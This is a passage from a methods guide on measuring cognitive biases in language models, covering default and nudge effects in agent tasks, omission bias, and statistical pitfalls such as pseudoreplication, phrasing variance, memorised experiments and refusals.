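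The study covered six set-ups: GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3-8B with reasoning off, and Gemini 3.8 Flash at low and high reasoning. Each received about 3,700 separate prompts. Jhang had 20 hypotheses for each set-up, or 120 possible tests, and used a trial run to drop those unlikely to be informative, for example because the model could already answer the questions correctly or the sample was too small to detect the effect reliably. That left 45 tests, and Jhang corrected for the number of tests in each experiment. None of the 45 were for Qwen3-8B, so its results are only descriptive.

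Eleven of the 45 tests confirmed an effect, all in the hindsight and conjunction experiments, and only one of those effects was clearly larger than its threshold. Asking for five estimates didn't consistently reduce bias. It could hardly have helped in the base-rate experiment, because the single estimates from all six set-ups were already within a few hundredths of a percentage point of the right answer.

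Experiment E used 32 everyday decisions about things like software settings, insurance add-ons and subscriptions. Each took place at sign-up or first set-up, before any payment, so the person had no experience with either option and nothing to lose by changing. The model gave the probability that option T was better for that person. Besides the neutral version, each item had three pairs of versions that favoured T and O in turn:

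- a label marking one option as currently in use, with the statement that it had been assigned at random
- a form with one option already selected, again at random
- a recommendation from an independent adviser who had reviewed the person's circumstances

These are the effects in percentage points when the model gave a single number, with 95% intervals that Jhang did not adjust for multiple testing:

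| Model | Label | Default | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −0.3 (−0.9 to 0.0) | 0.0 (0.0 to 0.0) | 49.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.3 (−1.3 to 1.8) | −1.4 (−3.1 to 0.2) | 53.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low | −0.5 (−1.6 to 0.2) | 0.0 (0.0 to 0.0) | 65.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high | 0.6 (0.0 to 1.9) | 0.0 (0.0 to 0.0) | 71.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b | −1.1 (−7.6 to 5.5) | 1.5 (−3.2 to 6.6) | 50.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | −1.6 (−9.7 to 6.6) | −0.5 (−8.9 to 6.6) | 64.9 |

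None of the 12 preregistered tests in this experiment confirmed an effect. An interval of 0.0 to 0.0 means the model gave the same probability on all 32 items, whichever option the form had selected.

The advice versions are a positive control, meaning a change that should affect the answer. Without them, a model that ignored every added sentence would look unbiased. Advice shifted the answers in all six set-ups by 50 to 72 points, so the models evidently processed the added text but gave little weight to the random labels and defaults.

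Jhang stresses that failing to confirm an effect doesn't prove there is none. For the four set-ups at the top of the table, the intervals lie well within ±5 points, so a sizeable effect on this task is unlikely. For gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-8B, the data don't rule out an effect of 5 points in either direction, but an effect as large as the 17 points seen in humans would be very surprising.

gpt-oss-120b showed a hint of bias when it gave five estimates. The label then had an effect of 4.0 points (1.0 to 7.0) and the default had an effect of 4.6 (0.4 to 8.7). Neither comparison was preregistered, and with so many intervals in the study, a few should exclude zero by chance. The five-estimate format much more clearly reduced the effect of advice, from 50 to 27 points in gpt-oss-120b and from 64 to 36 in Qwen3-8B, while GPT-6.1 Sol hardly changed. This reduction makes the judgement worse if the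 adviser knows the person's circumstances.

The biggest limitation is that every prompt with a label or a default stated that the assignment was random. Jhang's hindsight experiment shows how much one sentence of this kind can change a model's estimates. Models estimated how likely an outcome had been after learning that it had happened. Compared with the estimates it gave without knowing the outcome, GPT-6.1 Sol's estimates were 2.3 points lower when the prompt told it to judge from the situation alone and about 46 points higher without that instruction. Leaving out the instruction raised Claude Sonnet 5.5's estimates by only 4 points. Experiment E has no version with an unexplained default, which is the kind that people and models usually encounter.

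The answer format may also hide a weak preference for the default. A model that rates two options equally can answer 50%, and GPT-6.1 Sol's neutral answers averaged 50.6%. If it had to pick one, the default might break the tie.

### Defaults when information costs something

*LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2025) adapted a game from an earlier experiment on people. The game made models choose among options and charged them for information. A nudge is a change in how options appear that steers a choice without removing any option or changing the incentives much. The study tested eight models, which are now old: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o Mini, GPT-4o, o3-Mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Pro, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

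In the game, the player chooses one of several baskets of prizes. The player knows how many points each type of prize is worth, but the number of prizes in each basket is hidden, and the player loses 2 points for each number they uncover. In half the games, the player can first accept or decline a default basket. The default is always the basket with the most prizes in total, regardless of their value.

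Suppose prize X is worth 20 points and prize Y is worth 10 (an invented game).

| | Number of X | Number of Y | Total prizes | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basket 1 | 5 | 4 | 9 | 140 |
| Basket 2 (default) | 3 | 7 | 10 | 130 |

Accepting the default earns 130 points. Uncovering all four numbers uses 8 points but lets the player choose the better basket, for a net 132. But a player can't know beforehand that basket 1 is better. If the default is the best basket in 60% of such games and 10 points short in the rest, looking gains 4 points on average and uses 8, so accepting without looking is the better policy.

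People chose the would-be default basket 51% of the time in games without a default offer, and 88% of the time when it was offered as the default. With the offer, GPT-4o, o3-Mini and Claude 3 Haiku chose it almost every time, GPT-3.5 Turbo in 99% of games and Gemini 1.5 Flash in 94%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro chose it about 90% of the time, which was statistically indistinguishable from the rate for people.

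The word "hypersensitive" is strong for a gap of at most 12 percentage points, although people accepted the default so often that the gap could hardly have been larger. People turned the default down in 12% of games and GPT-3.5 Turbo in 1%, so the gap looks bigger when measured by refusals. People were also less likely than most models to accept the default at the first opportunity, before uncovering anything. By contrast, Gemini 1.5 Pro declined the default every time unless it had seen examples of human games, but it often chose the same basket later. A tester should therefore record both the first response and the final choice.

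Models also scored well by following the default. With a default, four of them earned 179.5 points on average, compared with 174.9 for people and 183.6 for perfect play. Without one, GPT-4o Mini earned only 143.0, less than the 150 points from choosing at random, because it spent too many points uncovering numbers. Cherep and colleagues found that models accepted the default about as often when it was the best basket as when it wasn't. People did the same, and anyone who accepts the default before uncovering any numbers can't tell whether it is the best basket.

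Suggestions provide better evidence of a problem. In some games, a message recommended a randomly chosen basket and revealed its largest number for free. When the message came at the start, people took the suggestion 37% of the time, while the models took it 62% to 99% of the time. With these early suggestions, all eight models earned less than people, at 137 to 159 points against 172. The revealed number was useful information, so following the suggestion was sometimes right, but the models gave it too much weight. When the message came after the player had chosen, people switched to the suggested basket 34% of the time. Most models switched more often, but Gemini 1.5 Flash and o3-Mini switched only 13% and 15% of the time.

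Step-by-step prompting and examples of human games didn't remove the models' sensitivity to nudges. *AI Agents Are Sensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, 2026), a journal article on the same task, reports that recent reasoning models can respond to nudges about as much as people do in some configurations, but they do so inconsistently and need a lot of computation. It concludes that models are far more responsive than people overall, and that nudges both raised and lowered the models' payoffs. The 2025 figures for defaults support a narrower conclusion, that most of the older models accepted a useful default slightly more often than people did.

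To turn this game into a test of bias, the tester could choose the default basket at random and tell the model so. A model with no bias would then treat it like any other basket. Without that explanation, the game would instead test whether the model assumes that defaults are good.

### Agents that operate a shop's website

Allouah and colleagues (2025) used a mock store to test the effects of position, prices and tags. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of preselecting products. Its agents used a web browser to buy groceries for a meal with friends. The simulated shop had six categories, such as bread, milk and coffee, with two products in each.

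The experiment used 3,600 agents running on GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a smaller model from each of the three companies. Half the agents ran with reasoning off and half with high reasoning. One group saw a neutral shop, one saw a shop with a product preselected in each category, and one saw a note that a product had the highest customer satisfaction. In each nudged group, half the agents were nudged towards one set of products and half towards the other, and the products appeared in random positions. If the nudge had no effect, agents should choose the nudged product 50% of the time.

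The researchers' statistical model gives these estimated shares choosing the nudged product:

| | No reasoning | High reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral shop | about 50% | about 50% |
| Preselected product | 92% | 86% |
| Highest satisfaction | 96% | 98% |

On the swap scale, 92% corresponds to an effect of 84 points and 86% to an effect of 72 points. Models varied widely around the averages. With high reasoning, Gemini 3.5 Flash kept the preselected product only 48% of the time, down from 84% without reasoning, while Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 100%.

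Halimeh and colleagues read the rise from 96% to 98% as a sign that reasoning makes agents more open to social influence. But a satisfaction rating is evidence about quality, and most shoppers would want an agent to choose the better-rated of two similar products. The rating condition works better as a positive control, like the advice in Jhang's experiment, than as a test of bias.

Experiment E and the grocery shop both used recent models and made each option the default equally often, yet the effects were near zero in one and 72 to 84 points in the other. The basket game also differs from both because its default was chosen to be a good option.

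| | Jhang | Cherep and colleagues | Halimeh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's answer | A probability | A basket | Products in a cart |
| How the default was set | At random, as the prompt stated | The basket with the most prizes | Balanced across the two products |
| Cost of rejecting it | None | Points for information | Extra clicks |
| Can the model express indifference? | Yes, by answering 50% | No | No |

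Any of these differences could explain the gap. An agent with no information about the user's tastes may have little reason to replace one brand of milk with another. Keeping the preselected product then harms nobody, but the shop still decides what the user buys. The agent may also treat the task as complete because the page already has one product selected in every category.

Two changes would make the shopping test more informative. The first is to make the agent click a button to confirm the preselected product, so that keeping it takes as much effort as changing it. The second is to make the preselected product more expensive than an alternative, so that the test measures the default's effect in money, as *A Cue's Hidden Price* does for a seller's cue. An agent that switches to save 1% is only using the default to break ties, but one that pays 30% more to keep the default is costing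 its user money.

How much an agent should trust a default also depends on who set it. A company's own purchasing team usually shares the company's goals. But a shop that preselects an extended warranty is probably trying to sell it, so an agent acting for the buyer should check that default more carefully. A tester can vary only who set the defaults on a form and see whether the agent makes this distinction.

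### Omission bias in moral choices

Sticking with a default can also be a sign of omission bias, which matters most in moral choices, where acting and failing to act can both harm someone. In *Large Language Models Show Amplified Cognitive Biases in Moral Decision-Making* (2025), Cheung, Maier and Lieder compared models with people on moral dilemmas and found that the models favoured inaction more strongly. Most of the models also leaned towards answering "no", so their advice could reverse when the question was worded the other way round.

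A model's tendency to answer "no" can look like omission bias, because most dilemmas ask whether to act. Suppose a driver carrying medicine to one clinic could divert to another that needs it more. The tester asks "Should the driver divert?" half the time and "Should the driver keep going?" the other half. If a model favours keeping going in 75% of answers to the first question and 55% of answers to the second (invented figures), it favours inaction 65% of the time on average, and the wording shifts the result 10 points in either direction. A tester who used only the first question would report 75%.

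Even the 65% may not reflect a preference for inaction, since the model could favour the first clinic wherever the van is heading. The tester can check this by swapping the act and the omission in a second scenario, where the van is already heading for the other clinic and must turn round to reach the first. If the share favouring the first clinic falls from 65% to 45%, the omission effect is 20 points. Both scenarios need both wordings, and the journey times have to match, or the delay will be a real reason not to turn round.

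People disagree about whether that shift is a mistake. Many moral philosophers hold that doing harm is worse than allowing it, so the act and the omission are different choices even when the outcomes are identical. That defence does not apply to a model that prefers courier B only because the contract renews by itself.

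## Ruling out chance, wording and memorised experiments

If a model rates a courier higher after "95% on time" than after "5% late", framing is only one possible explanation. The gap could be due to chance. The model might react to any edit at all, or only to this particular phrasing. It might be reproducing the published result of a famous experiment it has memorised. Refusals could have removed more answers from one version than the other, and an earlier message in the conversation could have changed the score. A tester can check each explanation separately.

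### Why 1,000 calls can amount to five observations

Suppose a tester writes five framing items and asks each version of each item 100 times, which makes 1,000 calls. These are invented shares choosing the certain option:

| Item | Gain version | Loss version | Shift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 50% | +30 |
| 2 | 70% | 50% | +20 |
| 3 | 60% | 50% | +10 |
| 4 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 5 | 40% | 50% | −10 |
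| Average | 60% | 50% | +10 |

The tester wants to know about framing in general, so there are only five observations, one shift per item. The shifts have a standard deviation of 15.8 points, so the standard error is 15.8 / √5, or 7.1. With so few values, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.78 instead of the usual 1.96. The interval for the effect runs from −10 to 30 points, so the test has not established any effect. If the tester instead treated the 500 answers to each version as independent, the interval would run from 4 to 16 points, which would look like a clear framing effect.

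Adding items narrows the margins of error a great deal, while adding calls barely changes them because it only measures the same five items more precisely. The margins below assume that new items would vary as much as these five.

| Items | Calls per version of each item | Total calls | Margin of error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 1,000 | ±20 |
| 5 | Unlimited | – | ±18 |
| 50 | 10 | 1,000 | ±7 |
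| 500 | 1 | 1,000 | ±6 |

Fifty items with ten calls each is usually the best of these designs. It is nearly as precise as 500 items with one call each, needs far less writing, and shows how stable each answer is.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the general rule for benchmarks: average the answers to each question first, then compute the standard error across those averages. Pooling all the answers is a form of what statisticians call pseudoreplication. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, uses a formula from survey sampling to show how much damage this does:

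design effect = 1 + ρ × (n − 1)

Here n is the number of observations per item and ρ is the correlation between observations of the same item. The design effect is the ratio of the true variance to the naive one. In the example, each item has 100 pairs of answers and ρ is only about 0.04, yet the design effect is about 5.

Items can also come in groups. Miller found that on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, accounting for this grouping raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points. The 1,000 anchoring tests in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* share 200 scenarios, so it is safer to count them as 200 units.

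Individual calls to the model are the right unit of analysis if the claim is only about one prompt. For example, a company that always sends the same text can learn how its model responds by sending it repeatedly. According to *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), repeated answers in fresh conversations may be independent draws from the model's distribution of responses to that prompt, but counting them as separate participants inflates the sample size.

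### Repeats, intervals and thresholds

*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2025) suggests 5 to 100 runs, depending on how much the answers vary. A tester can instead keep going until the estimate is precise enough, for example when the interval for the average is within ±0.2 on a five-point scale. The benefit of extra runs shrinks quickly. Miller calculates that, for right-or-wrong questions whose difficulty is spread evenly, collecting two answers per question instead of one cuts the variance of the average score by a third, four answers cut it by half, and unlimited answers would cut it by two thirds.

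Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't rule out chance. Lin notes that answers can still change because of rounding differences in the hardware, and because providers update models without notice. Miller adds that a lower temperature can make the result noisier, because turning slight preferences into fixed answers widens the differences between questions. In Miller's example, the variance between questions triples.

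Some research pipelines cache each reply and return it when the same prompt is sent again. Sending a prompt 100 times then produces 100 copies of one answer, which can't show how much the model's answers vary. Lin recommends turning caching off or adding a unique identifier to each prompt. Turning it off is better because an identifier is one more change to the text.

The easiest way to get an interval for an unusual score is a bootstrap that resamples items:

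1. Draw as many items as the test contains, at random and with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Keep all the answers that belong to each item drawn, and compute the score.
3. Repeat this several thousand times.
4. Take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the scores as the 95% interval.

*evalci* (2026), a free Python library for comparing models, does this for whole groups of related answers. The method needs a reasonable number of items. With only the five shifts above, it gives an interval of −2 to 22, which is much too narrow. *GYROval* cites about 50 groups as the usual minimum for clustered standard errors, a related method.

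Running many tests creates a different problem. With four biases and five models there are 20 tests, and if no bias exists anywhere, the chance that at least one of them crosses the usual 5% threshold is 64%, assuming the tests are independent. Two corrections are common. Holm's method limits the chance of even one false alarm, while the Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the expected share of false alarms among the effects that the tester reports. Here is how they treat four invented p-values:

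| p-value | Holm's limit | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg limit | Benjamini–Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.0125 | Effect | 0.0125 | Effect |
| 0.015 | 0.0167 | Effect | 0.025 | Effect |
| 0.030 | 0.025 | No effect shown | 0.0375 | Effect |
| 0.200 | 0.05 | No effect shown | 0.05 | No effect shown |

Holm's method starts with the smallest p-value and stops at the first one that exceeds its limit. Benjamini–Hochberg finds the largest p-value within its limit and counts it and all smaller ones as significant. Lin advises using Holm for a few main comparisons chosen in advance and Benjamini–Hochberg for a bounded set of exploratory ones. If the exploration has no fixed end, Lin would report intervals and make no claims of significance.

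The tester should also decide beforehand how large an effect must be to matter, as Jhang did with 5 percentage points. This lets the tester distinguish the absence of an important effect from a test too imprecise to detect one. With a 5-point threshold, an interval of 6 to 12 shows an effect that matters, and an interval of 1 to 3 shows a real but trivial one. An interval of −2 to 3 rules out an important effect, while an interval of −10 to 30 is too wide to confirm one or rule it out.

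The threshold also determines how many items the test needs. If items vary as they do in the example and each version gets ten calls, the tester needs about 210 items for an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point effect. The tester should estimate the variance for this calculation from a pilot of the same model. Models' answers usually vary less than people's, and Lin warns that a tiny sample will look sufficient if the tester puts this low variance into a standard formula and counts every answer as independent.

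### Does any edit move the answer?

A model's answers can shift reliably between two versions of a prompt even if it doesn't have the suspected bias, because any edit might shift them. To check, the tester adds a third version with a change that shouldn't matter and scores it the same way. In a hypothetical case where loss wording moves the answer by 12 points and a few typos move it by 10 in the same direction, framing explains very little of the shift.

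The classic study is Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*. They took opinion questions from the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel and changed them in five ways that are known to shift people's answers. They reversed the options, for example, added "don't know" to a scale, or turned a neutral question into one that began "Wouldn't you agree". For comparison, they made three changes that people can read past:

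- replacing an occasional letter with a wrong one
- swapping two letters inside each longer word
- scrambling all the letters of a word except the first and last

This produced 2,578 pairs of questions. Nine models, all from the Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 generation, answered each version 50 times at temperature 1. The researchers used the question as the unit of analysis, averaging the shift over questions and testing whether the average differed from zero.

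A human-like model would have shifted its answers after the five survey changes but not after the typos. No model did this, because every model had statistically significant shifts after typos. Even the most human-like, Llama 2 70B, shifted after a typo on the questions for three of the five biases. Chance can't explain these results. Across 135 comparisons (nine models, five sets of questions and three kinds of typo), a 5% threshold would produce about seven false alarms. Yet in 29 comparisons, both the base version of a Llama 2 model and its chat version shifted significantly.

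The chat versions, which were trained on human preferences, reacted less to the survey changes and more to the typos, with a larger typo effect in 23 of those 29 cases. A tester who compared the two kinds of model only on the survey changes would have missed the stronger reaction to typos.

These models are now several generations old, so the figures are out of date, but the design is still worth copying. Its weakness is its choice of meaningless changes. Scrambling turns "homes" into "heoms", which is easy for a person to read but may become an unfamiliar string of tokens for a model. It also changes most of the words in the question, whereas a framing edit may change only two or three. A fairer comparison would change about as many words as the framing edit, in the same place, without altering the tone, such as replacing "the courier delivers" with "the courier brings".

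### One phrasing among many

A test's result can depend on how its question is worded. In *Prompt architecture induces methodological artifacts in large language models*, Brucks and Toubia (2025) asked GPT-3, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 to judge how similar things were. They varied the order of the items, their labels, the framing of the question and whether the model had to justify its answer, and tested every combination. The framing and the request for a justification changed the size of the order and label biases, so a bias measured under one prompt may be larger or smaller under another. Telling the models that the order and labels were random removed neither bias. Testers who rely on a sentence such as "a coin flip decided this" should therefore check that it has the intended effect.

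The best evidence on how much phrasing matters for cognitive biases comes from a 2026 study by Pagliaro in the journal *Electronics*. According to Bose's summary, Pagliaro used paired prompts to test eight models for eleven biases, and split the uncertainty in each result into a part from sampling and a part from the prompt's phrasing. Phrasing contributed more uncertainty than sampling for most of the biases. Many effects that were large enough to notice were significant when individual answers were analysed, but failed a strict test that compared results across phrasings.

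An invented example shows how both analyses can be right. Suppose a tester runs 1,000 items in each of five phrasings and gets framing effects of 14, 9, 8, 2 and −3 points, an average of 6. With so many items, the sampling error is around 1 point, so the model certainly shifted on these prompts. But the five results have a standard deviation of 6.6, and an interval that treats each phrasing as one observation runs from −2 to 14, so the tester can't predict that a sixth phrasing would show a framing effect.

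More items can't solve this, as Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, sets out. In simplified form:

variance of the average = item variance / items + phrasing variance / phrasings + remaining noise / (items × phrasings × repeats)

The second term doesn't depend on the number of items, so in the example, a test with a single phrasing has a standard error of at least 6.6 points even with a million items. Four phrasings would lower that minimum to 3.3. A large test in one phrasing can be more misleading than a small one, because its interval shrinks around a value that may be off by several points. In Messing's simulations, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true value less and less often as the number of items grew.

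Other sources of error can matter more than phrasing. In Messing's analysis of a safety benchmark, phrasing by itself accounted for less than 0.5% of the variance in the average score, while the choice of model judge accounted for 43.8%. A further 12.4% came from judges reacting differently to different phrasings. On MMLU, all effects involving phrasing added up to 2.7%, and accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% over four phrasings. Wording may matter less in these tasks because 94% of the safety ratings were "safe" and exam questions have right answers. A choice between two nearly equal options is easier for wording to change. Because the sources of error differ so much between tasks, Messing recommends running a small pilot to find the largest before spending the budget.

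The alternative phrasings must mean the same thing. Messing keeps the task, the inserted content, the answer format and the amount of reasoning constant. In a paired test, the tester must also reword the control and treatment versions in the same way. Each phrasing needs repeated answers. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) warns that with one answer per phrasing, sampling noise looks like an effect of the wording.

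Researchers who are free to choose the phrasing can also easily find the result they want. Messing cites Baumann and colleagues, who examined studies that use models to label data and found that the choice of model and prompt could have reversed the direction of 68% of the statistically significant effects. Lin proposes that researchers register their phrasings in advance and disclose any they tried and dropped.

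### Named and memorised experiments

Thousands of textbooks and web pages describe the disease problem and its result. A model that reproduces the human pattern may have the bias, may be repeating a result from its training data, or may be giving the answers expected of a participant. Bose built PsyAgentBench to separate these explanations by varying two things independently.

The prompts differ in whether they name the experiment and whether they use its original material. The named version tells the model it is taking part in, for example, a study on anchoring bias, while the unnamed version presents the same task as routine work, with no psychological vocabulary. The textbook version uses the original material, while the invented version keeps the structure but replaces the disease in the classic framing problem with a fictional logistics failure, and general-knowledge quantities with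 made-up commodities.

If the model is repeating a memorised answer, the effect should appear with the textbook content and weaken with the invented content. If it is playing the role of a participant, the effect should depend on the name. A bias that is part of the model's ordinary behaviour should appear in all four combinations of content and name.

Bose ran each combination with 20 random seeds at a temperature of 0.7, and released 41,904 logged trials. These are the results for gpt-oss-120B without any added personality:

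| Effect | Textbook, unnamed | Textbook, named | Invented, unnamed | Invented, named | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring index | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 1.01 | 0.49 |
| Framing effect | 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.02 | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| Conformity | 0% | 83% | 0% | 39% | 37% |
| Sunk cost | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.35 |

The conformity test copies an experiment by Solomon Asch, in which several actors give the same obviously wrong answer before the participant speaks. The sunk-cost test checks whether money already spent makes the model continue a failing project.

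The framing effect depended almost entirely on the name in the prompt, but it was larger with the invented content, so the model wasn't just reproducing the published percentages. It could still have learned the general pattern of a framing experiment, or the name alone might work as an instruction. Bose proposes giving the prompt the wrong name, such as "a study on anchoring bias" above a framing problem, and seeing which behaviour appears. This would help to separate the explanations, but nobody has run the test on this benchmark yet.

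The model's response to a personality instruction is consistent with the idea that it is acting. When Bose told the model to be sceptical and comfortable disagreeing, and also named the experiment, the framing effect reversed, to −0.32 on the textbook problem and −0.46 on the invented one. In the conformity test, the model sometimes stated the correct answer and then wrote that it was following the group.

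Anchoring showed the opposite pattern. The name made almost no difference, and with all the personality settings included, the index was exactly 0 on known facts and between 0.90 and 1.01 on invented quantities. This contrast is weak evidence about memorised experiments, because the model knew the real quantities and had only the anchor to use for the invented ones. An invented item that supplied partial information, such as last year's prices for three similar commodities, would be a better test. Bose notes that the design allows for items the model partly knows, but the study contains none.

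Llama 3.3 70B showed the clearest sign of memorisation. When the prompt named the conformity experiment and included an instruction to be agreeable, the model followed the group in 46.2% of trials on the textbook task and 3.8% on the invented one. gpt-oss-120B followed the group in 96.7% and 85.8% of trials, respectively. The comparison is imperfect because the invented task was harder for the Llama models, which made errors on it even without a group present.

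PsyAgentBench has two serious limits. First, only the conformity test covers several models, so the results for anchoring, framing and sunk cost describe gpt-oss-120B and may not hold for other models. Second, the framing test has only one textbook scenario and one invented scenario. Each cell in the table contains about 160 framing answers, but the answers on invented content all come from the same scenario, so they count as one observation for a claim about invented content in general. The jump from 0.02 to 0.62 is far too large to be sampling noise, but the difference between 0.62 and 0.79 could easily come from the particular logistics story that Bose wrote.

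Other work also suggests that tests using published material overstate how closely models resemble people. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models*, slightly reworded 30 moral scenarios from earlier research. The models' ratings then matched people's ratings significantly less closely, though the size of the drop varied between models. Memorised ratings or a general sensitivity to wording would produce such a drop, so this kind of test needs a comparison with rewording that leaves the meaning unchanged.

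A practical test should therefore leave out the experiment's name and any psychological terms, and use several newly written scenarios alongside the classic one. Even new scenarios can enter training data once they are published. Current models may have seen the 30,000 tests from Munich, which have been public since 2024.

### Refusals and unreadable answers

Missing answers are harmless if they are rare or equally common in both versions. In one of Bose's experiments, they were neither. The task asked gpt-oss-120B to divide points between two arbitrary groups, to see whether it favoured its own. On the textbook version with the experiment named, the model refused 23.8% of the time with no personality instruction, but only 2.5% of the time when told to be agreeable and 1.9% when told to be sceptical. Naming the experiment raised refusals for the textbook groups, from 14.4% to 23.8%, and lowered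 them for groups explicitly created by a coin flip, from 19.4% to 10.0%. Refusals therefore removed a different share of answers from each condition, which could distort any comparison of favouritism between them.

Bose nearly missed this because the program that sorted the replies looked for refusals containing a straight apostrophe, as in "can't", while the model wrote curly ones. The program therefore filed the refusals as unreadable answers. Reading a sample of the discarded replies from each version is an easy way to catch such mistakes.

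A tester can work out how much the missing answers could matter by filling them in both ways. Suppose each version gets 100 calls, with these invented results:

| | Refusals | Chose the target | Share of usable answers | Possible range over all calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 2 | 64 | 65% | 64–66% |
| Treatment | 24 | 57 | 75% | 57–81% |

Among the usable answers, the effect is +10 points. If every missing treatment answer had gone against the target and both missing control answers had gone for it, the effect would be −9 points. In the opposite case, it would be +17. These cases are extreme, but they show that the refusals alone could account for the direction of the result.

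Repeating a question until the model gives a valid answer hides how often it fails to give one. Tjuatja and colleagues collected their 50 answers per question this way, so their results cover only valid answers. They also left out GPT-4 because valid answers were too hard to get. Researchers who repeat failed calls should report how many repeats each version needed.

### Messages earlier in the conversation

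Most bias tests begin with an empty conversation, while real users often ask for a decision after several messages. *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, from August 2026, measures the difference. It uses nine biases from the Munich benchmark, including anchoring, framing and status-quo bias, with 300 scenarios for each. Eight older models faced the control and treatment versions in three settings: with no earlier message, after a neutral message from the user, and after a message in which the user showed some bias. These are the average magnitudes:

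| Model | No message | Neutral message | Biased message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.350 | 0.436 | 0.401 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.424 | 0.485 | 0.446 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.393 | 0.293 | 0.330 |
| GPT-4o | 0.378 | 0.397 | 0.378 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.433 | 0.458 | 0.467 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.367 | 0.414 | 0.407 |
| Phi-4 | 0.437 | 0.488 | 0.470 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.342 | 0.400 | 0.372 |

The neutral setting is the most useful part of the design because it separates the effect of biased content from the effect of receiving any message. Llama-3.1-8B's bias magnitude rose from 0.350 to 0.401 after a biased message, but it rose even more after a neutral one, so the biased content partly offset the increase. A neutral message raised the magnitude in seven of the eight models and lowered it in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Messages that showed a particular bias also didn't increase that bias specifically.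 For example, anchoring scores hardly changed after any message, including those that showed anchoring.

The scores don't quite support the paper's conclusion that tests in an empty conversation underestimate the bias users will encounter. They record only the size of shifts in the answers, not their direction, so unstable answers also raise them. An earlier message could therefore have made the models more erratic without making them more biased, and signed scores would be needed to distinguish the two.

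The study also has fewer independent observations than its 24,300 rows, because each scenario has a single neutral message whose score appears in nine rows. If the significance test counted all nine copies, its t-value for the neutral message was up to three times too large. Correcting for this could lower Llama-3.1-8B's t-value from 13.3 to about 4.4, which is still strong evidence. The much smaller change in GPT-4o might no longer be statistically significant. Missing answers aren't a concern, since fewer than 1% of each model's answers were invalid.

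With only one neutral message per scenario, a tester also can't tell whether the effect comes from having a conversation or from something in that message. A tester whose application involves longer conversations should write several neutral openings and put the same one before the control and treatment versions of each item. The tester should also use the same model reply to the opening in both versions, because the reply becomes part of the prompt and the versions may otherwise differ before the suspected feature appears.

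## Comparing models: size, training, reasoning and overall scores

Two models' bias scores can differ because the models differ or because the tester treated them differently. A fair comparison rules out the second explanation by keeping the items, answer format, sampling, reasoning setting and testing period the same.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

The test items have to match in wording and option order as well as content. When *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) reordered the options and moved the correct answer in GPQA Diamond, a hard science exam, reasoning models' scores mostly changed by more than 5 percentage points. Two developers who used different orders could report a gap of that size between identical models.

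The amount of detail in the prompt also affects bias. *The Bias is in the Details* tested 45 models for eight biases and measured resistance to each bias as the share of answers that didn't show it. With more detailed prompts, average resistance to availability bias rose from 72% to as much as 87%. But resistance to overattribution, which means explaining people's behaviour by their character and ignoring their circumstances, fell from 67% to as low as 52%.

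All models should get the same format instructions. The tester should report unreadable answers for each model, because a model that fails to answer the hardest items is scored on an easier test. The tester should also collect the same number of answers per version from every model, because bias magnitude contains more noise with fewer answers.

Researchers can't always run every model at the same temperature. In the 45-model study, most models ran at 0.2, but one had a minimum of 1.0. This difference probably did little harm to the comparison, since temperature significantly affected only one of the eight biases when the researchers varied it in 20 of the models.

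Providers sometimes update a model without changing its name, so the tester should record each model's full version name and the test dates, and run all the models over the same few days. If one model's answers are from March and another's are from October, nobody can repeat the original comparison.

Because every model answers the same items, the tester can subtract one model's score from the other's on each item and then average the differences. Suppose there are 100 items, each model's scores have a standard deviation of 0.20, and the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.6 (invented figures). The standard error of the average difference is:

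√(0.20² + 0.20² − 2 × 0.6 × 0.20 × 0.20) / √100 = 0.018

The 95% margin of error is therefore ±0.035. Treating the two sets of scores as unrelated would give ±0.055, which is too wide to detect a real difference of 0.05.

Two models don't necessarily differ when one has a statistically significant bias and the other doesn't. If one confidence interval runs from 1 to 9 points and the other from −1 to 7, only the first excludes zero, but the estimates are just 2 points apart.

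### Size

*The Bias is in the Details* is the largest of these studies to examine model size. Psychologists wrote 220 scenario templates, and a program filled in each one 25 times. The models answered every resulting scenario at five levels of detail, giving more than 2.8 million responses. On average, the share of biased answers ranged from 17.8% for the best model to 57.3% for the worst.

Larger models generally did better. The clearest comparison is within the Qwen2.5 family, which has seven sizes, measured in billions of parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training). These are its resistance scores:

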